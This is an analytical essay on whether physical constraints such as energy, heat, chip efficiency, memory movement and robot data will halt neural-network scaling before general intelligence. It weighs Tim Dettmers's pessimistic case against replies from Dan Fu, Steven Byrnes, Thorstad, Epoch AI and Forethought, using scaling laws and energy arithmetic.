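# Power, heat and robots: do physical constraints limit the scaling of neural networks towards general intelligence?

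## What the question is, and the physics and hardware it turns on

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Neural networks have improved mainly because developers trained larger ones on more data, which takes more computation. Computers draw electricity and give off heat, and researchers disagree about whether the need for power and cooling will stop progress before neural networks reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do what people can do, or will only make progress slower and more expensive. The dispute extends to robots because, if general intelligence includes physical work, it needs a body that carries its own power supply and sheds its own heat.

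In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He starts from the premise that computation is physical and argues that GPUs, the chips on which most neural networks run, no longer improve meaningfully, that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources, and that perhaps one or two years of scaling remained. Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the AI infrastructure company Together AI, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that state-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The two then debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data to and from memory and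 Fu stressed the performance that better software could still extract. Neither disputes the physics, but they differ over how far current practice is from the limits and which limits matter.

### Three meanings of "limit"

Sometimes "limit" means a bound set by physics, which no machine can pass. The speed of light is one, and it already restricts how far designers can spread out a processor. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

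A ceiling on one technology is weaker, because it holds only while engineers keep using that technology. Nearly all chips today use CMOS transistors, and Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100 before improvement ends, give or take a factor of five. Their estimate leaves out analogue chips and several other departures from current design, so the ceiling would not apply to any of these that engineers made work.

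Scaling also depends on supply, meaning how fast factories can make chips, how fast utilities can add generators, and how much money companies can raise. No law of nature prevents any of these from increasing, but a supply limit can still constrain scaling before a physical limit does. A physical limit can also cause a supply limit. Once chips stop gaining efficiency, as Ho and colleagues note, the price of electricity sets a minimum price for computation, however cheap the chips become.

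Dettmers writes of a "clear physical limit on scaling", but his reason, that costs now grow exponentially, is evidence of a limit on supply rather than one set by the laws of physics. A supply limit may constrain scaling just as much, but more money or time would push it back, which is not true of a limit set by the speed of light.

### Energy, power and heat

The joule is the unit of energy. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Utilities bill for energy in kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours. Energy and power can run short separately. For example, a region may generate enough energy over a year and still lack the power to run every machine at once. A robot's battery holds a fixed amount of energy, and the robot's power draw determines how long that energy lasts.

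An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and almost all of that becomes heat because the chip does no mechanical work and stores little energy. The heat comes from switching. A digital circuit represents a bit (a 0 or a 1) by electric charge on transistors and the wires between them. To change the bit, the circuit charges or discharges them, and the current heats the material it flows through. Present designs do not recover the stored energy.

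Moving data takes more energy than computing with it. Ho and colleagues put the energy for one 16-bit arithmetic operation at about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and for fetching a single bit from separate memory chips at about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number thus uses as much energy as about 500 operations, so programmers try to use each number many times after fetching it. Heat also limits how tightly engineers can pack circuits. In an undated forum comment, tim_dettmers wrote that silicon could not match the brain's density of computation because it would overheat.

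The usual measure of efficiency is FLOP per joule, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 700 watts, that is 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Newer chips are more efficient. Efficiency also depends heavily on the number format. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy used by an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit operation uses a sixteenth as much energy as a 16-bit one.

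### The least heat that a bit can cost

Physics does set a minimum for one kind of step. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, considered what happens when a machine erases a bit, that is, resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the disorder of the memory falls. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must take up at least as much, in the form of heat. The least amount is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, that comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule therefore pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2. The slip hardly matters in an estimate as wide as theirs.)

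A 16-bit operation on an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the gap because each operation erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplication needs at least 30 transistor switches, and that the number of switches grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplication needs about 500. If every switch counts as an erasure, the H100 still uses about half a million times the minimum.

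Nobody expects ordinary chips to close that gap. A transistor working at Landauer's minimum would make constant errors because random thermal motion would flip its bits. The published estimates that Ho and colleagues collect for the energy of a reliable switch range from about 10 to 200 times the minimum. But Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, not to computation as such. "Reversible" logic keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and recovers the charge instead of dumping it. In principle it could use less energy than Landauer's minimum, though only with substantially redesigned devices.

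### What the computation buys

A network uses computation both in training, which sets its parameters once, and in inference, which runs the trained network to produce an answer or an action for each request. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the computation needed for training. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

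Recent frontier training runs take around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, that is enough to train a network of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Ostrovsky puts one chatbot answer at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP. A trillion answers, or only a thousand for each of ChatGPT's billion or so users, therefore use as much computation as the training run.

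More computation buys lower error, and the relation is surprisingly regular. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in text that it did not see during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of a scaling law:

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

Here C is the training compute, and L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above L∞ is the reducible error. The coefficient A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Halving it requires multiplying the compute by 2^(1/α). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says these laws are influential because they hold over so many orders of magnitude that researchers can use small, cheap models to predict the loss of a large, expensive one. The laws are still fitted curves, and no scaling law determines what a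 model can do at a given loss.

With an exponent of 0.05, halving the reducible error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Kaplan and colleagues obtained this older exponent in 2020 from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, using a formula with no floor, which in effect treats all of the loss as reducible. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor, in work known as Chinchilla after its model. The exponent for the part of the loss above the floor was about 0.15, so halving that part takes about 90 times as much computation.

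Later work has mostly confirmed the larger figure. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace the disagreement to the missing floor, the small size of the earlier models, and Kaplan leaving out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the Chinchilla data and got exponents of 0.16 to 0.178, which means each halving takes 50 to 75 times the computation. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive an exponent of one-sixth from theory, which means 64 times the computation per halving.

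The drop from a million to 64 is a smaller improvement than it looks, because the first figure is the increase in computation needed to halve the whole loss, and the second is the increase needed to halve only the part above the floor. For a model with a loss of 2.5 and Chinchilla's floor of 1.69, 90 times the computation halves the 0.81 above the floor and brings the loss to about 2.1, a fall of 16%. Kaplan's formula gives a fall of 20% for the same increase. The two curves nearly agree at this point and diverge only with more computation, where Chinchilla's flattens. Under Chinchilla's formula, no amount of computation can halve the whole loss to 1.25, because that is below the floor.

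The floor is also hard to measure. In the experiments of *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on how high a floor the fit allowed. A sum of two power laws fitted better still, and the one that dominated at large scale had an exponent of only 0.03. Those runs stopped at about 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a frontier run, so the 0.03 exponent is more a reason for caution than a measurement of current models.

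Liu and Gore think the exponent cannot be improved without a different kind of network, because it follows from general features of present designs, such as softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Better data and methods would then lower the coefficient A but not change the exponent, so software progress would reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a constant factor. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) propose a rival theory in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They use properties of the language itself, in particular how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, to predict the exponents for training on limited data. Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws even in networks that learned random walks on random graphs, where the data contain no power law. Their result is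 evidence against the simplest version of the view that scaling laws are inherited from the data, but it does not rule out Cagnetta's theory.

### The energy of one training run

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. At 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, the run would take 7 × 10¹³ joules if the chips were perfectly used. Real programs leave the arithmetic circuits idle much of the time while data arrive. If utilisation is 40% and the chips draw full power throughout, the run takes 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 50 GWh. Over 100 days, that averages about 21 megawatts (MW), the draw of some 29,000 chips.

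Ostrovsky reports that chips take less than half of the power in an AI data centre and cooling takes much of the rest, so the whole site would need more than 100 GWh and 41 MW. An American household uses about 29 kWh a day, so that much energy would supply more than 9,000 households for a year. If utilisation is nearer the 20% that Together AI gives, these totals double. They also cover only the final run, and companies use several times as much computation on experiments beforehand.

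The power needed to halve the reducible error once more depends heavily on the scaling exponent. If halving it takes 64 times the computation, the same chips would draw 1.3 gigawatts for 100 days. That is a very large project, but of the same order as the 1.7-gigawatt first phase of a data centre that Meta expects to open by early 2028. If halving it takes a million times the computation, the chips would draw about 22 terawatts, several times the output of all the world's power stations. Whether an argument that scaling must soon stop holds up can therefore depend on which exponent is assumed.

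### Two definitions of general intelligence

Dettmers complains that when people in the San Francisco Bay Area predict AGI, their definition leaves out physical tasks and ignores the resources required. He argues that a system that could do everything humans do would also have to do physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. Many forecasters use a narrower definition that covers only cognitive work. Under that definition, a system might count as AGI if it could do, say, 90% of knowledge-work jobs, even if it could not do even simple physical tasks.

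Under the narrow definition, all of the computation can sit in data centres, next to a power station if need be, so progress depends on how much efficiency, electricity and money their owners can find. The broad definition adds the weight of a battery, the heat that a moving body can shed, and the time a signal takes to reach a distant computer and return. It also adds the difficulty of collecting data, which has little to do with power. Dettmers holds that robots learn by scaling laws much like those of language models, but that data from the physical world are too expensive to collect. If he is right, a lack of data could prevent AGI in the broad sense even while the AI in data centres kept improving at everything else.

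## The case that physical limits will stop scaling short of general intelligence

Dettmers thinks people who forecast AGI treat computation as an abstraction and forget that a computer has to store every number and move it to the circuit that needs it. He has spent years researching how to run neural networks with fewer bits per number, which gets more out of the same chips, and he believes little improvement is left. His argument begins with the layout of a chip and ends with the price of robot data. The early steps are about physics, while the later ones depend on one technology or on what people will pay for.

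### Distance on a chip

A chip keeps the numbers it needs soonest in a small memory called a cache, next to the arithmetic circuits, and keeps others in larger caches further away. Dettmers points out that the larger caches are slower, even though they use the same technology, because signals have further to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data. Designers have therefore given memory a growing share of the chip's area, and Dettmers says it now fills almost the whole chip.

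He writes that the penalty for moving data grows with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay in a plain wire, but designers break up long wires with amplifiers, which makes the delay grow roughly linearly. The penalty does grow with distance, but more slowly than he says.

In one of his examples, he says that engineers could easily put 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second) on one chip, but that memory could never supply it with numbers. The example is flawed because heat would rule out the chip before memory did, though a heat limit also supports his general case. At the 0.15 picojoules per 16-bit operation that Ho and colleagues give, the arithmetic alone would produce 1.5 megawatts of heat. With 4-bit numbers, it would still produce about 94 kilowatts, compared with 700 watts for an H100.

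He then extends the argument to software. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, alternates between two kinds of step. One transforms the numbers for each token separately, and the other, called attention, gathers information from the rest of the text. Dettmers regards these as the simplest ways to compute locally and to retrieve distant information, and he judges the transformer "close to physically optimal". This is an expert's opinion about one design, because he gives no lower bound on the data movement that any equally capable network would require. On The MAD Podcast, he and Fu discussed what to watch in 2026, including alternatives to the transformer that were already in use.

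### Gains that engineers can make only once

Dettmers argues that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since added features that each give a one-time gain. They moved to 16-bit numbers, then added circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, faster memory stacked beside the processor, and hardware for moving blocks of data. After that they cut the numbers to 8 bits and then to 4. He says his own work on number formats found the best arrangements, and he expects any further change to trade memory use against speed.

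Number formats are his best example because a number can't be shorter than one bit. Manufacturers have halved the length of a number twice since the 16-bit format, to 4 bits, so only two more halvings are possible. He thinks the only gains left are from improving the rack, a cabinet of chips wired to work as one machine, and he expects those to run out in 2026 or 2027.

All of this concerns one technology. A 2026 workshop talk at Stanford supports part of the argument. Its slides describe the easy gains from specialised chips as "largely harvested", and show arithmetic speed still rising faster than arithmetic per watt. Their conclusion, that the field needs new algorithms, is milder than his. Ho and colleagues' ceiling of about 200 times the H100's efficiency also leaves more room for improvement than he allows.

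The 2018 date is hard to reconcile with the rest of Dettmers's argument. If better GPUs made scaling affordable, and GPUs peaked in 2018, progress should have slowed soon afterwards, but most of the progress in language models came later. Dettmers can answer that the one-off features kept costs down in those years, and that is probably right. His argument then depends on how many such features remain, which we can't tell from a list of those already used.

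### Linear progress and exponential resources

Dettmers relies most on the principle that "linear progress needs exponential resources", and he gives two reasons for it. The first is that resources take up space, so they interfere with each other more as a project gathers more of them in one place. The second is that ideas overlap. Two independent ideas can have a combined effect far larger than either alone, but most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones and add little. His evidence comes from physics, where experiments cost billions and have lately ruled out theories more often than they have confirmed new ones. He also cites a leading theorist who told him that the remaining work in physics is either incremental or made up. One field and one conversation are weak evidence for a principle that is supposed to hold in every field.

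Better evidence exists. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, collects several cases of research becoming less productive. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and only a huge increase in researchers and capital kept Moore's law going. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

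The semiconductor case also shows that an industry can sustain exponential growth in effort for decades if the growth is slow enough. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. If an eighteenfold increase in research effort kept up the pace, each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. Scaling laws require a far steeper increase, about 64 times the computation for each halving of the reducible error.

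Dettmers argues that while the price of computation fell exponentially, it offset the exponential growth in the amount needed, so progress could continue at a steady rate without spending more. Once the price stops falling, spending has to grow as fast as the amount of computation. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion. With the same chips and software, halving the reducible error would cost $64 billion, and halving it again would cost about $4 trillion. A 200-fold improvement in efficiency, if it lowered the price by the same factor, would pay for only about one and a quarter more halvings.

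This is the most persuasive part of his case. It assumes that software does not improve, but it allows for some further improvement in GPUs. It also does not establish how much more a model can do after one halving.

His history is also doubtful. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A frontier training run now takes about 300 times as much. Chips have not become 300 times cheaper to use since then, so much of the growth already came from larger budgets.

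### Why he includes robots

Dettmers considers robot data too expensive to collect and the physical world too complex in its details. He adds that specialised machines already run some factories without people, and that the tasks still unsolved are mostly not worth automating. His examples include stitching sleeves onto a T-shirt and unloading a dishwasher, which takes him two minutes.

These economic claims are in tension. He includes physical work in the definition because it makes up the largest sector of the economy. If employers still pay wages on that scale for it, a machine that could do the work would be very valuable. A task can also be possible for a robot but not worth the money. A system could be generally intelligent even if its owner preferred to unload the dishwasher by hand.

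### Whether "will not happen" follows

If each further gain multiplies the computation needed, the price of computation has stopped falling, and nobody has an unlimited budget, then there is some last gain that developers can afford. This rules out AGI only if AGI lies beyond that gain, and the 2025 essay contains no estimate of how much computation AGI would take. Its premises support a slowdown in progress from scaling, perhaps a severe one.

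Dettmers allows that progress can come from sources other than scale. He notes that Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese companies with relatively few resources, reached frontier performance, and that they might build the best model if they innovate beyond scale. He raises this as a danger to companies that have spent heavily on data centres, which would become a liability. It also counts against his case on AGI, because models could then keep improving after scaling ends.

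Said Achmiz, commenting in 2021 on Dettmers's earlier views, objected that hard physical limits cap how good a technology can become but not how cheaply factories can make it. Experience and larger production runs can keep lowering the price of a chip even after its design stops improving. The objection is partly right, but the chip's electricity still has to be paid for, so cheaper manufacturing only delays the problem Dettmers describes.

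His conclusion is easier to defend for the broad definition of AGI, since robot data could remain scarce however cheap computation became. But "too expensive" describes present prices and methods, so concluding "never" would require a further argument.

### The earlier estimate for the brain

Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, estimated that running the algorithms of a human brain takes at least 10²¹ FLOP per second. He concluded that a technological singularity, a period in which machines improve themselves so fast that they leave human intelligence far behind, was unlikely this century. In November 2017, he told a reader that AGI was at least a century away on current progress and that he expected it to take much longer.

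The main criticism came in a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, took the estimate apart term by term. Dettmers had multiplied these numbers:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10²¹

The first factor is the number of neurons, and the second is the number of time steps per second. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses, the junctions where it receives signals, and 250 branches that carry those signals inward. The remaining two fives are the number of recent time steps counted for each synapse and for each branch. Multiplying everything together means doing a separate calculation for each combination of a synapse, a branch and a recent time step for each.

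Byrnes objected that most synapses are not on the branch the estimate pairs them with, so a program could process the synapses, then the branches, and add the two amounts of work. That alone lowers the total by a factor of about 240. A program could also keep a running summary of each neuron's state instead of going back over 25 combinations of past moments. Most synapses are silent at any moment, which perhaps cuts the work by another factor of ten. Byrnes put the whole reduction at a factor of about 50,000. He meant only to show that 10²¹ was unsupported, and asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate for the brain. In December 2025 he added a note that he was more confident in this part of the post than ever.

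Dettmers called his figure an underestimate, citing discoveries that the connections between neurons process information themselves and that neurons can learn without firing. Byrnes replied that someone building a brain-like AI need not reproduce all the biology. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that showing AGI is out of reach requires a lower bound on the computation needed for human-level intelligence, while the computation needed to simulate a brain is an upper bound, since a more efficient method might exist.

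Byrnes deliberately did not address Dettmers's inference that a machine needing 10²¹ FLOP per second will not be built "this century". That inference now looks weak even on Dettmers's own figure. A million H100s at full speed would perform 10²¹ operations per second and draw 700 megawatts. At 20% utilisation, it would take five million chips and 3.5 gigawatts, about twice the first phase of the data centre that Meta is planning. Making the chips work as one brain would be much harder than buying them. Learning would also take far more computation than running, since twenty years at 10²¹ FLOP per second comes to about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 6,000 frontier training runs. Still, in raw arithmetic, the machine that Dettmers's essay put beyond this century is now within an order of magnitude of what companies build.

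Byrnes also linked to a later comment in which, he said, Dettmers went further and called AGI "physically impossible with classical computers". The attribution is sound, since the comment comes from the account tim_dettmers, whose profile describes a doctoral student at the University of Washington and visiting researcher at Facebook. The comment dates from about 2020, because its author mentions having written on the subject five years earlier.

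Byrnes quoted it accurately but left out two qualifications. Dettmers made an exception for quantum computers, which he thought might overtake classical ones in 2035 if error correction proved efficient enough. He was also describing a system that does not make "silly" mistakes. He wrote that if AGI only had to solve problems better than people do on average, he would roughly agree with a colleague's forecast, which he evidently considered much more optimistic than his own. Much of his disagreement with other forecasters was therefore about the definition of AGI.

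### Thorstad on energy and heat

Thorstad uses physical limits for a narrower purpose, to argue against the singularity hypothesis. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude. Even steady exponential growth might be too slow for that, since a thousandfold increase at 2% a year takes almost 350 years.

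One of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt involves energy and heat. Packing more transistors into a fixed area has greatly increased the energy flowing through circuits, which overheat if it rises too far. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Thorstad treats the decline of Moore's law as an example of the difficulties that any path to better AI will meet. He also warns of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

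He offers these reasons to put the burden of proof on those who predict a singularity, not to show that one is physically impossible. He finds that the best-known arguments for a singularity, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not meet that burden. Dettmers draws a much stronger conclusion from similar premises. He calls superintelligence "a fantasy" and expects even a very capable AI to fill gaps in what machines can do without advancing the frontier much.

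In the discussion below Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* (2024) of the paper, one reader asked whether Thorstad meant that energy costs had risen faster than computation, which would matter a great deal but would be false. The reply offered references on heat and noted that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI to need an energy breakthrough, but it did not answer the question. A modern chip draws more power than an old one but uses much less energy per operation, so the trouble with heat is not evidence that computation has become more expensive.

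One weakness of Thorstad's version of the exponential-resources principle is that it depends on how progress is measured. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computation brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. But the usual chess rating is a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program whose rating rises steadily therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. The same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on another, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

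A reader of Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the same paper raised a further objection. In growth models, growth can accelerate even when ideas become harder to find, provided that AI can replace most human labour and its output can pay for more AI workers. The research workforce then grows as it produces results, and may grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. A reply defending Thorstad conceded that diminishing returns are not "a decisive obstacle", only one of five reasons for doubt. Physical limits matter in that debate because they could stop the workforce from multiplying, but Thorstad does not give the figures for power and chip supply needed to show that they would do so in time.

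### The forecast after one year

Dettmers's record before 2025 gives some reason for caution. In the comment of about 2020, he expected chips to reach all the physical limits "within a couple of years", after which models would not improve much. He allowed for about two more orders of magnitude of capability, and one or two more from networks that use only some of their parameters at a time. Training compute has grown by about two and a half orders of magnitude since GPT-3, which is within that allowance. But he was wrong to predict that models would not improve much, because they improved enormously.

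In December 2025 he wrote, "We have maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He also suggested that meaningful improvements might end with Google's latest Gemini model, but they continued. In January 2026 Fu said on The MAD Podcast that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could already write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip is used and some of the hardest code in the field. By December agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models had largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025.

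Dettmers's next essay, *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, appeared a month after the forecast and urged readers to learn to work with agents. But when he built an agent system for his email and timed himself, he found that plain Gmail was faster.

The evidence from 2026 rules out the reading that models had already stopped improving when he wrote. It does not refute the forecast about scaling, which allowed for one or two more good years. It also does not show that scale produced the improvement, because developers changed their training methods, data and software too, and benchmark scores do not separate the effects of those changes from the effect of a larger training run.

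The longer of his two deadlines passes at the end of 2027. By then it should be clear whether developers have trained models with several times the computation of 2026 models, and whether the extra computation lowered the error about as much as the scaling laws predict. If both happened and more growth is under way, his forecast will have failed. It should also be clear whether racks of chips are still becoming more efficient with each generation, which he expects will not happen. If training runs have stopped growing, the reason will matter, because he predicted that further improvement would become "physically infeasible". If a company stopped because it lacked investors, or because a government or its own safety staff objected, that would not confirm his prediction. The claim in his title has no deadline, so even a complete halt in scaling by 2027 would not prove it.

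## The case that limits slow progress without halting it

Someone can accept what Dettmers says about memory and distance and still expect AGI. Today's chips may have enough idle capacity to allow further progress. The physical limits may be very far away, or electricity may be so cheap compared with human labour that its cost will not stop anyone. These arguments are independent, and they have different weaknesses.

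### Idle capacity

Fu's reply to Dettmers, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, focuses on chip utilisation. According to Together AI, he cites DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 as training runs with about 20% utilisation, and says the figure for inference is often in the single digits. He thinks designing software and hardware together could deliver the next order of magnitude in performance. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* similarly criticises forecasts for usually counting the peak speed of chips, even though most of that capacity goes unused.

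Part of the gap depends on which peak speed is used to calculate utilisation. Nesov, writing on LessWrong, analyses Meta's published figures for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta trained on 32,000 GPUs using 8-bit numbers. Each chip performed 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 20% of an H100's 8-bit peak. Because the 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak, the same speed would be almost 40% of the 16-bit peak, and the run used no more energy than a 16-bit run at 40% utilisation. Together AI lists training with 4-bit numbers among the gains still to come. This would speed up training but could easily lower the utilisation figure.

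Idle time in inference is harder to remove because much of it comes from the data movement that Dettmers stresses. *Is a compute crunch coming?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, describes two stages of inference. The chips first process the whole prompt in parallel, then produce the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they have to fetch the network's parameters again and use the KV cache, which stores results for the earlier text.

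*Token economics* (2026) shows that a data-centre GPU can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, a server must therefore use each parameter it fetches for about 300 answers at once. If the network uses only an eighth of its parameters on any one token, the server needs about 2,400 answers in progress, and with 120 it can use at most 5% of its arithmetic capacity. Serving more users doesn't reduce the KV cache data fetched per conversation, because each conversation has its own cache.

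The ratio of 300 has hardly changed from Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, to its Rubin chips. This counts against Dettmers's claim that memory keeps falling behind arithmetic, at least for the memory stacked beside the processor. It also means the idle time is no easier to avoid on newer chips.

Programmers can work around some of these limits. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so each fetch from memory serves several tokens. Mega-kernels merge many small GPU programs into one, so the chip does not wait between them. Fu discussed both on The MAD Podcast. AI agents that write GPU programs could speed up this work.

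Dettmers agrees that software can still help companies with too few users to fill a large server. He thinks it could let them run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run theirs. But he calls the largest deployments "ultra-efficient", which is hard to reconcile with single-digit utilisation. The leading companies publish too little about their servers for outsiders to tell who is right.

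Suppose Fu is right and developers raise training utilisation from 20% to 100%, which no real program achieves. They would get five times the computation from the same chips. Halving the reducible error takes 64 times the computation, so a fivefold increase lowers it by about 24%. A more realistic doubling lowers it by 11%, and the tenfold increase that Fu hopes for lowers it by 32%.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that each year the power needed to train frontier models has doubled and AI hardware has become about 40% more energy-efficient. Together, these trends increase training compute about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, doubling utilisation provides as much compute growth as eight months of these trends, and a fivefold gain provides as much as about a year and a half.

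The argument is weakest here. Dettmers complains that hardware makers have relied on gains they can make only once, and higher utilisation is another such gain. It delays the problem of exponentially growing resource needs but doesn't change it.

Fu's point that models lag behind hardware has the same limitation. The models people used in late 2025 had trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had barely come into use. For example, Nesov thinks Meta should have had at least 100,000 H100s for Behemoth, three times the number it used. So models could keep improving for a while even if companies stopped building data centres. But the lag is a fixed delay, so the gains from it end once models trained on the new clusters are out. Still, an extra year or two matters when Dettmers gave scaling only one or two more years.

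### The distance to the physical limits

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, looks much further ahead. It estimates how far AI could progress if AI systems took over the work of improving software, designing chips and manufacturing them. The calculation leaves out human constraints such as regulation. Forethought calls the paper a "rough research note" and says it has less confidence in it than usual. The paper measures progress in effective compute, which counts a doubling of software efficiency as a doubling of computation.

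| Source of growth | Forethought's steps | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP and training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, a gap of 5 orders. Software could then improve on the brain by another 4 to 10. | about 12 |
| Chip technology | CMOS has about 200-fold left. Landauer's limit allows 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, against about 10¹³ today. | 2 to about 6 |
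| Chip production | AI's share of world electricity could grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply 3,000-fold. | about 5 |

The rows add up to as much as 23 orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another nine for solar panels in space that capture all the energy the Sun emits.

Software accounts for more than half of the total and has the least evidence behind it. Forethought wrote before GPT-6 existed and estimated its training compute at 10²⁹ FLOP by assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Recent frontier training runs use about 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousandth as much. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is as capable as a person, software is only two orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, and the range for software falls from 9–15 orders of magnitude to 6–12. If the model is less capable, the gap is wider, but nobody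 has a good measurement of how much.

The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from two researchers, Davidson and Houlden. Their reasons are sensible enough: people spend little of their lives in focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution had to fit the brain to a body. But these reasons are hard to turn into numbers. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two explains that they interviewed various people, asked them to guess the size of the gains, and had others review the results. He calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper's model allows. The estimates could be too high or too low, and he agreed with a critic that a wider range would put more weight on very large gains.

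The upper figure for chips is too high for ordinary logic. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, eight because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out, plus a few for the steps in between. But a real multiplier erases many intermediate results. By Ho and colleagues' rule, an 8-bit multiplication takes about 120 transistor switches, and a reliable switch uses 10 to 200 times Landauer's minimum. That leaves room for a gain of roughly 1,000 to 25,000 times, or three to four and a half orders of magnitude, rather than Forethought's six and a half. To get nearer Forethought's figure, engineers would have to build largely reversible chips, which recover the energy of the intermediate steps. Forethought treats reversible computing as a possible bonus on top of its estimate, but the estimate already includes part of the benefit.

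The chip production row needs updating because AI has grown so fast. Forethought assumed that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would have needed about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The world generated about 31,800 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 3,600 GW. On that basis AI's share was already about 0.8%, which reduces the room for growth from a hundredfold to between 12 and 36 times.

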